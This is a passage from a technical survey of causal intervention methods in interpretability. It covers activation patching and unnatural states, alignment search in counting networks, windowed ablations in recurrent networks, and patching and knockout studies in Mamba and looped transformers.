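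A result can be valid even when the distance is large. If a later layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and that layer's output is the same as without $v$. A departure is also harmless if the network uses only the sign of a value and the sign stays the same. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim, because an experimenter who wants to know what the network computes inside that layer may still be misled.

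The danger is that an unnatural state can produce the expected answer by an unexpected route. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three units,

$$u_1 = [0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5]_+,\quad u_2 = [h_2 - 0.5]_+,\quad u_3 = [h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is above zero and "B" otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). None of them activates $u_3$. Adding the difference between the class averages to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer changes to A, as an experimenter would hope, but only because $u_3$ is now 0.5. The experiment has found a way to produce A that the network never uses.

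Moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes the flip, and Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the unnatural state caused it. But this mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A either. An average of natural states can evidently be unnatural itself, which is also a reason to be careful with mean ablation.

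Such effects may not show up in the contexts an experimenter tests. In an extended version of the network, the network normally gives a third answer, "C", only when a separate context value exceeds 1. After the patch, 0.75 is enough. Tests with context values below 0.75 would not reveal the change.

Their proposed correction applies when the experimenter trains a set of directions to swap. Besides rewarding the right behaviour after the swap, the training penalises unnatural states:

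$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{behaviour}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}})\right).$$

Here $\hat h$ is the patched state, $h_{\text{CL}}$ is an average of natural states that have the values the swap should produce, and $\epsilon$ sets the penalty's strength. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering the swaps' success rate. On synthetic data, training on a version of the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for training on behaviour alone, and the learned directions worked better on classes not used in training.

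The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values, which may be scarce, and its target is again an average. It reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and Grant and colleagues say that it can't guarantee that no hidden pathway remains. It doesn't directly help with freezing a state or blocking attention, where the experimenter doesn't train any directions.

### Why natural donors are better than noise

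Random noise may put the network into states that never occur in training, as Zhang and Nanda suspected. Its effect also depends heavily on the amount. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. With too much noise, it may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. An early disturbance also passes through more layers than a late one, so it can grow more and make early layers look more important than they are.

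A donor state from a similar prompt usually stays closer to normal, but it adds new information as well as removing the information under study. For example, a state from a prompt about the Louvre removes information about the Colosseum and adds information that favours the answer "Paris". Ahmad and colleagues distinguish the two operations on their scale, where a complete swap is a dose of −1 and removal is a dose of 0. Donors from unrelated prompts avoid favouring one particular rival answer, but their effects vary so much that McGrath and colleagues used 15 donors for each prompt.

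One useful control is a donor prompt that should not change the answer. "The Pantheon is in" has the same answer as "The Colosseum is in", so copying the landmark's state from one to the other should leave "Rome" in place at every layer. If the copy makes "Rome" less likely at some layers, the intervention itself is disrupting the computation there, and an equally large drop with the Louvre as donor would be little evidence of when the model uses the landmark.

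## Recurrent networks that carry one state through a sequence

In a recurrent network such as a GRU or an LSTM, a step is one position in the sequence. An earlier token can affect later outputs only through the state that each step passes to the next.

This makes a standard transformer experiment, replacing the whole state at one token, uninformative in a recurrent network. Suppose a recurrent network has read "The keys to the cabinet", and an experimenter replaces its entire state with the state from a second run, which has read "The key to the cabinets". The network then continues exactly as the second run would have, given the same next words. The same is true at every step, so a curve of the effect over time would always be flat. In a transformer, later tokens can still attend to the other tokens' states, so the result isn't known in advance. To learn anything about a recurrent network,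 an experimenter has to replace only part of its state.

The network also can't reread earlier tokens, so any information it has about them must be held in its state. The open questions are which part of the state holds the information, whether its form changes over the sequence, and which steps alter it.

### Correcting an LSTM at the subject

In an early experiment of this kind, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018, *Under the Hood*) studied subject-verb agreement in a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 units. Given "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model should assign a higher probability to "suggests" than to "suggest". This requires it to retain the information that "estimate" is singular across three other words. The task is harder when nouns of the opposite number, which linguists call attractors, come between the subject and the verb.

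They first looked in the state for the verb's number (singular or plural), using sentences with five words between subject and verb and an attractor three words after the subject. They trained a separate probe at each step and tested it at all the others. Probes from the five steps between subject and verb worked fairly well on one another's states, but probes from the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The network evidently holds the number in one form at the subject and in another afterwards. Someone with only a probe trained at the subject could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that the network loses the number one word later.

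In sentences where the model went on to choose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened right after the subject. An LSTM layer keeps two vectors, a hidden activation and a memory cell, so this model's full state consists of four. They changed the state by a small step that reduced the probe's error $E$,

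$$h' = h - 0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h},$$

and then let the model read the rest of the sentence as usual.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test set contains 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so these gains are 3 and 18 sentences. In the example above, the model originally preferred "suggest" by a small margin. The change at "estimate" barely changed the score for "suggests" but lowered the score for "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44, four words after the intervention had ended. Probes also remained more accurate at later steps, even on the LSTM's internal gates, which the experimenters had not modified.

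The network therefore carried the correction forward and used it. This doesn't establish that errors normally arise at the subject, since Giulianelli and colleagues don't report testing corrections at other words. A correction just after the attractor might have worked as well or better. They also don't report testing a change of the same size in a random direction, although it would be surprising if any disturbance could produce the improvement. Each correction used the right answer for that sentence, so the method tests the state but isn't a practical way to improve the model.

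### Swapping a running count

In their counting study, Grant and colleagues made a more precise change in both recurrent networks and transformers. Each sequence has between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, then a trigger token, after which the network must produce the same number of response tokens and then an end token. With two demonstration tokens, a sequence might be D₃ D₁ T R R, followed by the end token. They left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of the training data to test whether the networks could generalise to them. All the networks in the main comparison solved the task more than 99% of the time.

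There are several ways to solve it. A program could keep a single count that goes up with each demonstration token and down with each response token, and stop at zero. It could also keep two counts, one for each kind of token, and stop when they are equal. Either program also needs a phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared.

To find out which program a network resembles, Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for directions in the state that carry one variable of the program. They rotated the state with a learned matrix $Q$, swapped some of the rotated coordinates with those of a donor run, and rotated back:

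$$h' = Q^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{recipient}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{donor}}\big].$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ has ones for the coordinates to be swapped, usually 16 or 64 out of 128, and zeros elsewhere. The step in each run was chosen at random, so the donor's state often came from a different point in the sequence.

Suppose the donor has processed three demonstration tokens and no trigger, so its count is 3. The recipient has processed one demonstration token, the trigger and one response, so its count is 0 and it should stop. If the swap transfers only the count, the recipient should stay in the response phase and produce three more responses before stopping. Grant and colleagues trained $Q$ on 10,000 such cases and tested it on new ones. Their alignment score is the share of cases in which the network produced every token the program predicted after the swap.

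The table shows results for two versions of the task. The Multi-Object version has three kinds of demonstration token and a separate response token. The Same-Object version uses one token for both purposes. The last two columns show results with a more flexible linear map in place of the rotation.

| Network and variable | Multi-Object, rotation | Same-Object, rotation | Multi-Object, linear map | Same-Object, linear map |
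|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, single running count | 0.946 | 0.370 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| GRU, demonstration count | 0.481 | 0.250 | 0.917 | 0.974 |
| GRU, response count | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.922 | 0.981 |
| LSTM, single running count | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| LSTM, demonstration count | 0.542 | 0.860 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| LSTM, response count | 0.537 | 0.801 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

With a rotation, the Multi-Object networks fit the single running count far better than the two separate counts. The separate counts score about a half, but this probably overstates their fit, because the running count equals the demonstration count while both runs are still in the demonstration phase, so both programs predict the same output there.

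One rotation had to work at every step in both phases, so the count keeps much the same form throughout the sequence, unlike the grammatical number in the agreement LSTM. But the count isn't perfectly discrete. In the GRUs, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, as one might expect if the count is a position along a line. Grant and colleagues point out that the data used for both training the networks and running the search contained more small numbers than large ones, which could also explain part of this pattern.

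In a small LSTM with a 20-dimensional state, two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both gave the predicted output in only 39.9% of cases. The failures didn't follow any consistent pattern, such as being off by one. A linear map with a single direction, which draws on many neurons, did better, reaching 82.6% for the count in the same network.

### When the alignment failed

The GRUs that used the same token for demonstration and response scored only 0.370 for the running count. They solved the task and could keep the count only in their hidden state, so the low score reflects how they encoded the count, not a failure to keep it.

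Grant and colleagues plotted the states of one such GRU along the two directions of greatest variation. During the demonstration, the state moved along a line. At the trigger, it jumped back to the start of a parallel line and moved along it in the same direction, at a speed that depended on how many tokens the GRU had processed. They wrote a program that likewise sets the size of each response step according to the count, but it reached only 58.1% with a rotation.

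The linear map raised the score for the running count to 0.991. A rotation keeps the directions for different variables at right angles, so each variable needs its own part of the state, whereas a general linear map lets these directions overlap. But with the linear map, the same GRUs also scored above 0.97 for the two separate counts. The running count is the difference between those two counts, so a linear map can build one program's variable out of the other's. A high score therefore shows that an experimenter can control the count, but not which of the two programs describes the network.

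The linear map can't fit every program. The program with variable step sizes reached only 72.2% in the Multi-Object GRU and 89.4% in the Same-Object GRU. More flexible maps might remove this limit. In their separate study of unnatural states, Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map could align a network with any algorithm.

### Small transformers count again at every token

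The transformers in the counting study had two layers with one attention head each. Grant and colleagues replaced the state of a response token after the first layer with that of a response token from another sequence, usually at a different point in the count. If later tokens relied on a running count in that state, the number of remaining responses should have changed to match the donor. Instead, the later outputs matched the recipient's original sequence in 96.4% of cases. Swapping the whole state is informative in these transformers, whereas in a GRU it would have changed the later outputs every time the counts differed.

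The choice of layer matters because any running count that the next token could use must be in the state between the first layer's attention and the second's. Tokens cannot be combined into a count before the first layer's attention, and the second layer's attention is the last step that can pass that count on.

The swap doesn't rule out that later tokens use the state, because both states came from response tokens and could contribute equally to a sum over all tokens. Grant and colleagues tested this idea with a third program, which gives each demonstration token the value +1 and each response token −1, and recomputes the sum at every step. When they swapped the part of a token's vector that carries this value, transformers with rotary position encoding, a common way of marking token order, behaved as predicted in 80.0% of cases. The running count scored 0.127 in the same networks.

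The remaining 20% is partly due to position, because in the ordinary task a token's position determines how many tokens came before it. Grant and colleagues trained additional transformers on sequences with empty tokens scattered among the demonstration tokens, so that position no longer determined the count. The score rose to 93.5%, and swapping the whole state still left the output unchanged in 94.9% of cases.

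An even smaller transformer, with one layer and no position encoding, shows how the sum works. With values $v_i$ and strengths $s_i$, its attention computes

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

If all the strengths are equal, $a$ demonstration tokens and $b$ responses give $(a-b)/(a+b)$, which is zero exactly when $a=b$. Adding the term for one more response token to both sums should then make the network stop one response earlier. Grant and colleagues added such terms inside the attention calculation of a trained network, and the stopping point moved as predicted in every case.

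### How many layers a running count needs

Grant and colleagues also offer a proof that the two-layer transformers couldn't have done it any other way. Suppose each cumulative state depends on the previous one and the current token,

$$s_i = g(s_{i-1}, x_i),$$

and the model has to work through them in order. Before the first attention layer, only position 0 has its state. In the first layer, position 1 can read $s_0$ and compute $s_1$. Position 2 can't use $s_1$ yet, because attention reads the states that entered the layer, so it has to wait for the second layer. Position $t$ therefore needs at least $t$ attention layers. Even the shortest sequence, with one demonstration token, has its response at position 3, which is out of reach for two layers. With twenty tokens, the last response is at position 41.

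The proof assumes that the cumulative state can advance only one position per layer. Attention can read every earlier position at once, so the theorem applies only to models that build each state from the previous one. It doesn't apply to the one-layer transformer, which computes the total it needs by adding all the tokens at once and doesn't build the next position's total from it.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes another way to cope with too few layers, for the harder problem of following a series of permutations. Because $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$, a transformer can combine neighbouring pairs in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on. Sixteen updates then take four layers instead of sixteen. Experimenters can recognise this method by patching, because the stretch of the sequence they have to overwrite to change the answer roughly doubles with each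 layer. A model with too few layers to count step by step therefore has more than one alternative, and only experiments can show which one it uses.

A transformer can also get more steps by writing. Each token it produces goes back in at the first layer, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer at the next position. Grant and colleagues mention this as a way for transformers to carry a cumulative state. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tests something similar in Qwen and Gemma models, which list items from a long text before saying how many there are. The list wasn't numbered, so the models couldn't read off how far they had got. Copying the state at one list item to the previous item influenced which item the model retrieved next. The contrast between recurrent networks that hold a count and transformers that recompute it therefore applies to small transformers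 that don't write out their work, and shouldn't be extended to transformers in general.

### Ablating neurons in a time window

Learned directions show what the state contains, but not which neurons and connections maintain or change it. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (NeurIPS 2025) combines two techniques to find them: ablating chosen neurons during a window of time steps to see whether the network still performs its task, and calculating how strongly each neuron influences each other neuron at each step. A later version is *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (ICML 2026). Both abstracts give the main findings without effect sizes or window lengths.

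The second technique treats the network as approximately linear around its current state. A small change $\delta h_t$ in the state then leads to

$$\delta h_{t+1} \approx J_t\,\delta h_t, \qquad (J_t)_{ij} = \frac{\partial h_{t+1,i}}{\partial h_{t,j}}.$$

The matrix $J_t$ is called the Jacobian, and its entry $(i,j)$ is the effective connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ at that moment. In a simple network with the rule $h_{t+1} = \tanh(Wh_t + Ux_t)$, this entry is

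$$(J_t)_{ij} = (1 - h_{t+1,i}^2)\,W_{ij}.$$

The effective connection therefore changes from step to step with the activity of the receiving neuron, although the weight $W_{ij}$ is fixed.

Each technique has blind spots, which a memory made of two neurons can illustrate. Let both follow the same rule,

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_{t,1} + 2h_{t,2}),$$

so that each excites itself and the other. If both are active, they settle at about 0.999 and stay there, which stores one bit. If an experimenter sets one of them to zero for a single step, both return to 0.96 at the next step and to 0.999 at the one after. If the experimenter silences it for as long as one likes, the other stays at 0.96 by itself and restores its partner once the window closes. Only silencing both together erases the bit. Ablating single neurons would suggest that neither matters.

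The Jacobian does no better here. The connections that hold the bit all have weight 2, but their effective strength is only about 0.003, because the neurons are so close to their maximum that a small change in input barely affects their output. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), a study of a simulated zebrafish, addresses this by averaging the Jacobian over eleven artificial states. The average describes the overall wiring better but loses the information about timing. Ablating groups of neurons in a window avoids both problems if the experimenter finds the right group.

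The state with both neurons at 0.999 is an attractor. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) defines an attractor as a set of states to which a network's state converges from typical starting points. Attractors make windows harder to interpret because a disturbance either fades after the window closes or moves the state to a different attractor, where it may stay for the rest of the sequence. A small difference in the disturbance's strength can therefore determine whether its effect lasts.

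### From known circuits to mouse data

The 2025 study first tested the method on networks whose workings were known. In a ring attractor, neurons form a circle, and a bump of activity on it represents a direction or another circular quantity. The method recovered the circuits that keep the bump still, move it smoothly around the ring, and make it jump. A second task was to infer the hidden state of a random process from its outputs. The circuits the method identified for this task decoded the hidden state as well as the full network did, and they were robust to noise.

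How much that match shows depends on what replaces the rest of the network. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this in ten models of a fly's visual system with wiring based on a real connectome. A set of connections passed if it reproduced the full model's response to at least six of eight clips of moving patterns while the other connections were ablated. When the ablation set those other connections to zero, a step-by-step search found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any model. When the ablation instead replaced them with their average value for the same clip, the search found a passing set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages already contained information about the clip, so the selected connections had to add little to reproduce the response.

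The 2025 study tested its method on a flip-flop task, in which a network has to remember the latest signal until a new one replaces it, and the right behaviour also depended on a changeable context. The networks obeyed Dale's law, a rule from biology under which each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. The method identified separate circuits for keeping the memory, switching it, and controlling it according to context. Excitatory neurons that reinforce one another dominated the memory circuit, while inhibitory neurons were also involved when the memory switched. When the context changed, the memory circuit remained stable and a separate gating circuit changed its effective connections. Averaging over the whole sequence would have merged the memory and gating circuits.

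Neither a whole-state swap nor a curve of the total effect could reveal this separation, since holding and control happen at the same steps in different neurons. The memory circuit's stability is weaker evidence if it is judged from the Jacobian alone, because neurons near their maximum, as in the two-neuron memory, have tiny effective connections that would barely change however the context changed. Ablating each circuit during the context switch would give stronger evidence. Removing the memory circuit should erase the stored signal, while removing the gating circuit should leave the signal intact but stop the network from responding correctly to the new context.

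The 2026 version applies the method to networks with anatomically constrained connections, trained on the Allen Institute's recordings of mice performing a visual task. It links a class of inhibitory neurons called VIP cells to the processing of unexpected images, and finds that they contribute causally only at certain times. The experiments also suggest that the timing of these cells' activity drives the network's prediction error, the signal that an image differs from the one predicted. The interventions were made on a model rather than on mice, and networks with different internal circuits can fit the same recordings. A direct test would be to silence VIP cells in mice at the times identified in the model, much as Guo and colleagues silenced whole patches of cortex.

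## State-space language models

In a state-space language model such as Mamba, an experimenter can replace one layer's recurrent state and leave the other layers' states and the residual stream alone. The outcome is not known in advance, whereas replacing a GRU's whole state at some token turns the recipient run into the donor run.

### Inside a Mamba block

Mamba has no separate attention and MLP sublayers. Each layer is a single block, which Sharma and colleagues divide into parts that one can patch. With $h$ for the residual stream and $s$ for the recurrent state, layer $\ell$ computes at token $t$

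$$\begin{aligned}
a_{\ell,t} &= W_a h_{\ell-1,t}, & u_{\ell,t} &= \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(a_{\ell,t-3},\dots,a_{\ell,t})\big),\\
s_{\ell,t} &= A_{\ell,t}s_{\ell,t-1} + B_{\ell,t}u_{\ell,t}, & y_{\ell,t} &= C_{\ell,t}s_{\ell,t},\\
g_{\ell,t} &= \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g h_{\ell-1,t}), & h_{\ell,t} &= h_{\ell-1,t} + W_o(y_{\ell,t}\odot g_{\ell,t}).
\end{aligned}$$

The short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it, and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The result enters the recurrent state, from which the block reads out $y$. The gate is part of the network, like those in a GRU, and its output $g$ depends only on the current token's residual state. The block multiplies $y$ and $g$ entry by entry, and $W_o$ turns the product into the block's output.

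Every patch has two timings, a layer and a token position. Suppose an experimenter patches layer 20 at "Jordan" in the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played". Patching the residual state after that layer can affect "played" only through layers 21 and above. The same is true of patching $y$ or $g$, because neither changes layer 20's recurrent state. Patching $s$ does change what layer 20 itself reads at "played".

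How long that change lasts depends on the tokens in between. If the patch changes $s$ by $\delta$ at token $t$, the difference in the same layer $n$ tokens later is

$$A_{\ell,t+n}\cdots A_{\ell,t+1}\,\delta .$$

A patch's change to the state is multiplied by $A$ at each later token. This is exact because the update is linear and $A$ depends on input from the layer below, which the patch cannot affect. A channel that keeps 90% of its content per token retains 35% of the change after ten tokens, and one that keeps half retains 0.1%. A patch that works near the end of a prompt can therefore fail near the beginning.

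### An early and a late site

Sharma and colleagues (2024) were the first to trace factual recall through a state-space language model. They compared Mamba-2.8b, a first-generation Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters and 64 layers, with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They took 400 facts from six relations, such as an athlete's sport or a company's headquarters, and swapped each subject for another from the same relation.

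Restoring single residual states had strong effects at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers and at the prompt's last token in the later layers. Causal tracing had found the same two sites in GPT models. In Mamba, the effect at the subject's last token was strong up to about layer 46 and negligible above it, while the effect at the prompt's last token jumped to 1 just after layer 46. The information needed from the subject had evidently reached the prompt's last token by then. The shift was less abrupt in Pythia.

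Sharma and colleagues then restored the parts of the Mamba block in windows of ten layers. The recurrent output $y$ had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer, while the block's whole output had strong effects at both sites. In Pythia, the MLP outputs matter only at the early site, but no part of the Mamba block shows this pattern. The gate output comes closest, with a slightly stronger effect at the early site, but its effects are very weak everywhere.

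### Why nothing in Mamba matches the MLP

Mamba's block multiplies $y$ by $g$, which may explain why neither stands out when restored alone. A transformer's attention and MLP sublayers each add their output to the residual stream, so restoring one puts back its full contribution. In Mamba, what $g$ contributes depends on $y$. Suppose $y=2$ and $g=3$ in a clean run, with a product of 6, and both are 1 in the corrupted run. Restoring $g$ alone gives 3, restoring $y$ alone gives 2, and restoring both gives 6. The separate gains of 2 and 1 add up to only 3 of the 5 points lost.

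A severing test by Sharma and colleagues fits this account. When they restored the residual state at the subject's last token below about layer 27, holding either $y$ or $g$ at its corrupted values considerably weakened the recovery, and holding the whole block output weakened it most.

They also subtracted the separate effects of $y$ and $g$ from the effect of the block's output, and found a large remainder at the early site, which they take to confirm the role of $W_o$. But $W_o$ is a fixed matrix, so restoring the block's output is the same as restoring $y$ and $g$ together. The remainder measures how $y$ and $g$ combine, along with any distortion from the probability scale, and is not separate evidence about $W_o$. Editing doesn't single out one component either, because ROME could insert new facts through $W_a$, $W_g$ or $W_o$ over a range of early and middle layers.

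### Blocking a token that the state has absorbed

Attention knockout works in a transformer because each pair of tokens has its own attention score. In Mamba, the final token doesn't look back at the subject. It reads a state into which the subject and every other earlier token have been blended. Since the update is linear, one can still calculate how much of $y$ at token $q$ comes directly from an earlier token $k$ (leaving out the layer index):

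$$y_{q\leftarrow k} = C_q\,(A_q\cdots A_{k+1})\,B_k\,u_k .$$

Sharma and colleagues tried subtracting this term, but Mamba could often still refer to the blocked token. The convolution mixes part of $a_k$ into $u_{k+1}$, $u_{k+2}$ and $u_{k+3}$, so information from the blocked token still enters the state through later tokens. Removing it accurately is hard because SiLU comes after the convolution.

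*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) examined associative recall, a task in which a model sees pairs of keys and values and must give the value for a repeated key. Mamba did this by induction, which means finding the earlier occurrence of the key and producing what followed it. It used its short convolutions for this rather than its recurrent component, so a knockout limited to the recurrence could miss the mechanism that performs the recall.

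As a workaround, Sharma and colleagues replaced $a_k$ with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, so that no information specific to token $k$ passes through either the convolution or the recurrence in that layer. They tested 700 facts using windows of ten layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 50% in the early-middle layers. Blocking the whole subject caused one dip in the earliest layers, where the model combines the parts of a name, and another at layers 43 to 48, around the change of roles they had found with patching. Blocking only the subject's last token caused a dip around layers 20 and 21.

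The workaround cuts a token off from all later tokens at once, so it can't show when information from that token reaches the final one. It also changes $y$ at the blocked token itself. The dip around layer 20 could therefore reflect disturbed processing at the subject instead of lost transfer to later tokens. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that Mamba needs to have recognised the full name by that depth to recall facts about it.

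### Cutting single links

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* returned to intervening on single pairs of tokens. It set the direct term above to zero for a chosen pair and left the convolution intact. The study blocked what the final token receives from different sources, within windows of nine layers. It used 672 facts that all its main models answered correctly.

| Source blocked | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
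|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Drop in late-middle layers | Drop in late-middle layers | Drop in late-middle layers |
| Relation | Large drop in early layers, fading later | Drop in later layers, then a rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise |
| First token | Clear drop | Little effect | Little effect |
| Final token itself | Little effect | Drop in the last layers, then a rise | Little effect |

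Only the subject's timing matches across all three. Its drop comes roughly 70% of the way up the network, consistent with layers 43 to 48 of 64 in the 2024 study. The relation's timing seems to conflict with that study, where blocking the non-subject tokens did the most damage in early-middle layers. Both results can be correct because the 2024 method also blocked information from passing between those tokens. The tokens may exchange information in earlier layers and pass it to the final token in later ones.

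In Mamba-1, when the final token could not read its own contribution in the last layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. *Mamba Knockout* does not explain this odd result. Cutting this connection may raise the probability of whichever answer is already most likely. The study included only facts that the models got right, so this effect would always look like better recall. Repeating the test on facts that Mamba-1 gets wrong would show whether this is the reason.

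Information can also still leak through the convolution. In "Beats Music is owned by", the word "by" comes three places after "Music", so if each word is one token, the final token's convolution still reaches the subject. The large drops show that the recurrent path matters, but a small drop doesn't rule out that information passed.

The study also separated channels by how quickly their contents decay. Cutting the subject's link to the final token in only the slowest third of channels had nearly the same effect as cutting it in all of them, while cutting it in only the fastest third had almost no effect. The product of the $A$ terms makes this result likely, because a fast-decaying channel has lost most of its information about the subject by the time the model reaches the end of the prompt.

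### The state sink in Mamba-2

Mamba-2 groups the channels of each layer into heads and computes one step size $\Delta$ per head from the current token. The larger $\Delta$ is, the more of the old state the token overwrites. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied what they call the state sink, the unusually high $\Delta$ at boundary tokens such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. The name comes from the attention sink, the heavy attention that many transformers give to the first token.

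To locate it, they selected heads whose $\Delta$ rose clearly at the opening marker but at none of the three other kinds of token they checked. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, these were 254 heads, about 5% of the total. They then removed the outputs of these "specialists" in all layers and compared the rise in the model's loss with the rise from removing the same number of random heads. Loss is in nats, and one extra nat means the right token's probability falls by a factor of about 2.7.

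The specialists passed this test, but so did a second set of the same size, containing the heads with the highest activations. The two sets shared only 13 heads (11 of 251 in the smaller model). Jiang and Zhang therefore also removed the shared heads and the rest of each set separately. The table gives the extra loss, compared with removing random heads, on the first eight tokens after the opening marker and on predicting newlines.

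| Heads removed | 1.3B, after marker | 1.3B, newline | 2.7B, after marker | 2.7B, newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Highest activations | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Highest activations without shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

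At least one remainder does clear damage in every column, so the shared heads can't account for all the damage. But both remainders do clear damage only in the last column. In the smaller model, the specialists seem to pass only because of the 11 heads they share with the other set, since their remaining 240 do less damage than random heads.

Removing either set hurts performance, so the two are not interchangeable circuits. They seem to be overlapping parts of a wider mechanism. To call one set a complete circuit, an experimenter would have to show that it still works when the rest is disabled.

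The choice of intervention mattered as much as the choice of heads. Changing the token-dependent part of $\Delta$ in the specialists moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while removing their output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. These predictions therefore clearly depend on the specialist heads, but hardly on the high $\Delta$ that defines the sink. In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own $\Delta$, setting it to zero raised the loss after the opening marker almost as much as removing the output did (1.71 against 1.87 nats in the 2.8B model). However, this intervention was stronger than the one in Mamba-2, which left a learned default value of $\Delta$ in place.

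Removing the specialists also stopped Mamba-2 2.7B from retrieving a fact from a 1,024-token text. Its successes fell from 30 out of 30 trials to none. Removing the same number of other heads with large $\Delta$ values left retrieval intact. In Mamba-1 2.8B, however, removing non-specialist channels with large $\Delta$ values also broke retrieval, so more than one set of channels in that model passes this test too.

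A successful ablation therefore shows that a set of heads contributes to a behaviour, but not whether the behaviour depends on that set alone. Jiang and Zhang recommend choosing a second set by a different rule and removing the parts that the two sets don't share. They say that earlier localisations in models with shared gates need this check, and cite the 2024 study of factual recall as an example. However, that study used a Mamba-1 model, whose channels don't share a gate, and its main result concerns whole residual states. Their objection applies more strongly to a claim that one component of the block stores the fact.

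### Two carriers for the same information

The residual stream and the recurrent state can hold the same information at a single token, but that information can appear and disappear at different times in each. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) translated both into vocabulary words, using each one's average effect on the model's final layer. They gave Mamba-2 2.7B a question about the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands. In the recurrent state of block 28, "Seattle" stayed the top-ranked word from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every block during "its northern border" and came back at the final token. Someone who looked only at the residual stream might have concluded that the model lost the city and worked it out again.

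This result comes from one selected prompt, and in another the intermediate concept appeared only in the residual stream. Edits give some evidence that a model can use the contents of its recurrent state. On Mamba-3, changing a concept in the recurrent state alone produced the requested answer to a two-step question in 16 of 90 trials. Changing it in both the recurrent state and the residual stream never did, so editing every copy is not necessarily the better test.

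Removing and replacing the output of the same layers can also lead to different conclusions about what they do. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied Qwen3.5-9B, which combines recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers. The model had to look up one of eight words in a short dictionary. Removing the recurrent part of layers 16 to 18 made the attention layer just above almost stop attending to the right entry, but later attention layers compensated and accuracy stayed at 100%. When Zeng and colleagues instead replaced the output of those recurrent layers at the final token with the output from a prompt about a different word, the model answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. Transplanting the recurrent state also redirected the look-up. Removal alone would have suggested that these layers were dispensable, but in the intact model they determine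 which entry it looks up.

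## Looped transformers: holding information or recomputing it

If a concept is present in the second pass of a looped transformer and again in the fourth, the state may have held it in between, or the later passes may have recomputed it. In September 2026, Wang and Reid tried to find out which happens in two looped language models by intervening during only some of the passes.

The first model, Ouro-2.6B, runs its stack of 48 layers four times. The prompt enters only once, before the first loop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained the model to predict the next token from the state at the end of every loop (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025).

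The second, Huginn-0125, loops a core of only 4 layers. Two ordinary layers before the loop encode the prompt, and two after it prepare the output. In the design that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, the encoded prompt $e$ enters again at every pass:

$$e = P(x),\qquad s_0 = \text{random noise},\qquad s_k = R(e, s_{k-1}).$$

A learned matrix, the adapter, combines $e$ with the state before the core's layers run. In training, the number of passes varied randomly around an average of 32, and the loss was computed only on the final output. Wang and Reid ran 16 passes and compared the model with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer transformer.

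Feeding the input in repeatedly is an older idea. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) added it on the intuition that a state may lose or distort information as it passes through the same block thousands of times. Huginn also receives the prompt repeatedly, while Ouro's state must retain any information that later steps need.

### An address for every pass

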